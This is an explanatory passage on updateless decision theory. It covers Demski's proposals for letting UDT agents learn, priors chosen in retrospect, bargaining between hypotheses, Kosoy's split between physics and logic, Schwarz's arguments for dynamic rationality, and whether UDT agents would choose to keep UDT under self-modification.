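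### Restricting the prior

The other approach keeps UDT and limits how much any possible world can depend on what the agent does in another. For example, a prior might give no probability to a predictor who bases more than a year of payments on one toss. A UDT agent with this prior would have no reason to keep paying after 52 weeks. It would satisfy Learning-UDT in this case without abandoning P₀.

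Demski's imaginary critic says that the restriction either needs some reason to think reality obeys it or amounts to advising people to be deluded. Demski concedes that a predictor who keeps returning, or Lizard World, could exist. He defends the restriction as an assumption for studying learning. Theorists who study exploration often assume that there are no traps, whether or not they believe it, because an agent that might ruin itself cannot safely learn by trial and error. Permanent ties between worlds could similarly prevent a UDT agent from learning.

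He also suggests that a limit might come from the agent's finite mind. A tie exists for the agent only if it believes that the predictor's simulation matches what it would do, and an agent with limited resources can hold only finitely many such beliefs at a time. This might justify some limit, but hardly one of 52 weeks, because the single belief "this predictor will keep using the same toss" is enough to produce endless payments.

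It remains unknown whether any prior is both rich enough for an agent to learn what problem it faces and restricted enough for classic UDT to satisfy Learning-UDT.

### Bargaining between heads and tails

Scott Garrabrant and the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor each suggested treating the agent's hypotheses as parties to a bargain, instead of weighting them by fixed probabilities. In Demski's example, the agent has $500, and the predictor will ask for $100 five times on the same toss. The agent chooses the number of payments that maximises the product of the amount it would have after heads and the amount it would have after tails. This is John Nash's bargaining solution for the case where each side would get nothing without a deal.

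| Payments | Final wealth after heads | Final wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | 20,500 | 300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | 30,500 | 200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | 40,500 | 100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | 50,500 | 0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice. By expected value with even odds it would pay all five times, ending with an average of $25,250.

One can also describe the bargain as a changing prior. When an agent maximises a product, a small gain to one side counts in inverse proportion to what that side already has, so heads and tails count equally before any payment. The weight on heads falls to 300/20,800, or 1.4%, after two payments and to 0.65% after three. A payment is worth making only if this weight is above 1/101, so the agent stops somewhere between two and three payments. No fixed prior with linear utility would make it pay twice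 and then strictly prefer to stop, because every request offers the same terms.

Demski calls this part of his essay hand-wavy. The world where the coin lands tails only loses by paying, and the other world has nothing to offer it in return, so they would have reason to make this deal only as part of a larger one. He hopes bargaining might also justify ignoring the lizards, on the grounds that they demand too much from the other worlds, but nobody has worked this out.

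### Which prior is the right one

The critic in Demski's dialogue argues that an agent must trust its own prior. If it compares beliefs by the decisions they would lead to, it will rate its own highest. At the lever machine, an agent with a prior of 0.4 thinks adopting 0.7 would only make it pull the right-hand lever, which it values at 4, instead of the left-hand one, which pays 5.

The argument assumes that the agent can write out the alternative beliefs in full. But the agent can prefer someone else's beliefs to its own when it doesn't know what they are. Suppose it trusts an inspector who will report a probability of either 0.1 or 0.7, which it considers equally likely. If it follows the report, it will get 5 half the time and an expected 7 the other half, which averages 6. The critic points out that this requires no change of prior, since the agent can treat the report as an observation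 and condition on it. Demski answers that the agent would have to represent every set of beliefs the inspector might hold, and these may be as large and complicated as its own.

Demski then asks the critic which prior to give an AI system that follows UDT and already has the right preferences. The critic would give it the human prior. Nobody knows exactly what that is, so the system would have to find out. Suppose the designers have narrowed it to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster by the standards of the other. The critic agrees that the system should learn which is correct and use it, rather than compromise between them forever. Demski says people are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse.

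A reader objected that ordinary UDT can already do this, by adopting a policy that depends on what it finds out. Demski replied with a case in which an agent doesn't know whether puppies or rainbows are valuable, and starts with even odds. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are valuable, a world full of puppies is worth 90 if puppies are, and whichever isn't valuable is worth nothing. Before it acts, the agent will see evidence that settles the question. In the last column, under either hypothesis, what the agent would have made if the evidence had gone the other way counts as much as what it actually makes.

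| Policy | Only the actual world matters | Both possible worlds matter |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whatever the evidence shows to be valuable | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

If only the actual world matters, the agent does best to follow the evidence. If both worlds matter, it makes rainbows even after discovering that only puppies are valuable. Demski calls hypotheses of the second kind "nosy neighbours". The reader doubted that they made sense, and Demski agreed that they might not. He argues that a broad prior will contain a lot of nonsense, which an agent may be unable to recognise without learning something first.

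Dai agreed that there are real problems here but thought they belonged more to philosophy than to learning. He considers whether priors are purely subjective an open question, and thinks that working out what they should contain is part of philosophy's task. His view may be closer to Demski's than it looks. Macé and colleagues also want agents to be able to revisit their commitments if they discover better principles for setting priors, and Demski thinks that choosing a prior to use with UDT requires a standard beyond accuracy, since the most accurate prior would already be certain how every coin lands. Demski suggests that a toss counts as fair if the agent can naturally place it in a sequence of tosses that seems to settle near even odds, with no pattern the agent could exploit.

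### Physics and logic

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, agrees that no agent can both learn and be perfectly updateless. She compares this to the problem of traps. She proposes that an agent keep judging by its prior when it is uncertain about physics, but learn about logic.

An agent could then keep paying over a coin toss, which might have come out differently, but would eventually stop paying over a digit of pi. Kosoy has developed a criterion that limits how much an agent can lose compared with the best policy. She expects it to imply something like Eventual Learning but has not proved this. Her proposal doesn't help with Lizard World if the agent regards the lizards as physically possible, and it requires a clear boundary between facts that could have been different and facts that could not. Kokotajlo questioned whether agents can draw that boundary when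 they reconstruct a prior.

### Why earlier beliefs should count

All sides in this dispute assume that an agent's earlier probabilities matter to what it should do now. Many philosophers deny this and hold that a rational agent matches its beliefs only to its present evidence. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues against them with a series of strange cases.

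In one example, a woman spends the week building an exact duplicate of her own brain in a vat and activates it on Friday. The duplicate has the same experiences and apparent memories as she does. If her present evidence is all that counts, she should now think it about 50% likely that she is the duplicate. Schwarz thinks she should remain confident that she is not. She knew on Monday everything she would learn by Friday, and none of it gave her a reason to doubt who she was.

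If she changes her mind anyway, she will lose money. In a version where she duplicates her whole body, she pays $0.90 on Monday for a ticket that is worth $1 if she ever went to school. On Saturday she is no longer sure that she did, and sells it for $0.60. She could also deceive herself on purpose. If she had a lump that might be cancer, she could arrange for 100 duplicates whose lumps are all harmless, and then become at least 99% confident that hers is harmless.

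These arguments count against discarding old beliefs whenever present evidence alone would support different ones. They don't show that an updateless agent should keep its prior. Schwarz's agent is supposed to learn from new evidence, and he mentions possible exceptions for agents that acquire new concepts or can improve their beliefs without drawing on relevant evidence. Macé and colleagues, like Demski, want the agent to revise its prior in those situations.

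Critics of dynamic rules ask why an agent should start from its own old beliefs rather than those of somebody equally well informed. Schwarz answers that conditioning describes how one state of belief should develop into the next, and isn't advice to an agent looking for beliefs to adopt. His short summary, *Dynamic rationality*, adds that if only present sensory input counted, people would have to suspend most of their beliefs about their surroundings whenever they closed their eyes. An open-minded agent can't give the same answer about its new prior, because it never held that prior. It chose the prior in retrospect, so it has to be able to justify choosing it over another.

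### Whether UDT would choose UDT

One of the main arguments for UDT is that an agent following another theory would rewrite itself to act as UDT does, while a UDT agent would not rewrite itself. *pitfalls of building udt agents* describes this argument and questions whether it gives people a reason to build such agents. The argument also depends on UDT being reflectively consistent, and in 2024 Demski knew of no theorem showing that it was.

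Lukas Finnveden thought it probably was not. His reasoning starts from a case in his essay *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* in which Alice and Bob each choose a program to act for them. Each program can then pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can deploy a program that never pays or one that follows an updateless version of EDT. She thinks Bob is equally likely to deploy either kind, and that if both programs are updateless, they will almost certainly act alike. Nobody can observe or predict anyone else's choice.

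If Alice deploys the updateless program, it will reason that paying costs $1 and brings in $10 half the time, for an expected gain of $4, so it will pay. But Alice follows ordinary EDT and doesn't regard her choice of program as evidence about what Bob or his program will do. If q is her probability that Bob's program pays, she compares these two values:

- deploy the updateless program: 10q − 1
- deploy the program that never pays: 10q

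She deploys the program that never pays. Her successor's choice would be correlated with that of Bob's program, but her own is not, so she has no reason to pay.

Finnveden argued that an updateless agent would do the same. Its decisions today and tomorrow are different events and may be correlated with different things. From today's perspective, letting tomorrow's decision depend on correlations that today's does not share would be a mistake, so the agent would choose a successor that ignores them. The outcome would be different if Alice and Bob could see which programs the other had deployed, since each could then reward the other for choosing the updateless one.

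Demski replied that agents tile only under certain assumptions, so the useful question is which ones UDT needs. Here it would be enough to assume that choosing an action has the same correlations as rewriting oneself earlier to ensure that action. He thought this fit Yudkowsky's view that such results should cover environments that respond only to an agent's policy, not to how the agent arrives at it. Everitt and colleagues needed a similar assumption to show that their realistic agent would not harm itself.

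Finnveden accepted that the assumption would defeat his counterexample but found it implausible in practice. He compared a person deciding how to program an AI system with the vastly more intelligent system making the same decision a thousand years later. The person's choice would mostly correlate with other people's choices, and the system's with those of other such systems. Demski said that if UDT fails to tile without the assumption, he would still consider it a success for the agent to choose a sensible successor.

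An open-minded agent may also want to change itself. Macé and colleagues think it would become closed-minded only if staying open-minded took more computation, if it feared coming to hold beliefs it now rejects, or if others treated closed-minded agents differently. In the game of Chicken, for example, an ordinary predictor swerves for a closed-minded Alice but not for an open-minded one. Alice could not have become closed-minded for that reason at the start, though, because she had not yet thought of crazy predictors.

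Demski described the tiling problem as analysing when one agent will deliberately modify another. That description comes from *seeking collaborators*, a call for help in finding reflectively consistent theories inspired by UDT. He, Hsia and Rapoport have since proved a tiling theorem. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* reports that an agent following UDT 1.0, which chooses an output for each input separately, has no strict preference for modifying itself if its prior is coherent and it is logically omniscient, meaning it already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

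No real agent is logically omniscient. *Tiling Without Omniscience* replaces omniscience with a weaker condition on how the agent learns about logic. It also lets another of the theorem's assumptions fail by some amount, provided the average failure over all rounds so far shrinks to zero. This average can shrink to zero even if the failures never stop. For example, if the assumption failed by 1 unit in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the average would be 0.1 after a hundred rounds and 0.01 after ten thousand.

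In *coherent care*, Demski says he is planning a further theorem and does not consider UDT perfect. The existing theorem does not show whether an agent's prior is good. A prior is coherent if its probabilities obey the laws of probability, so a prior that gives Lizard World a probability of ½ can be coherent. An agent that met the theorem's conditions with such a prior would have no strict preference for changing itself, and would keep refusing the mugger on Earth to benefit the lizards.
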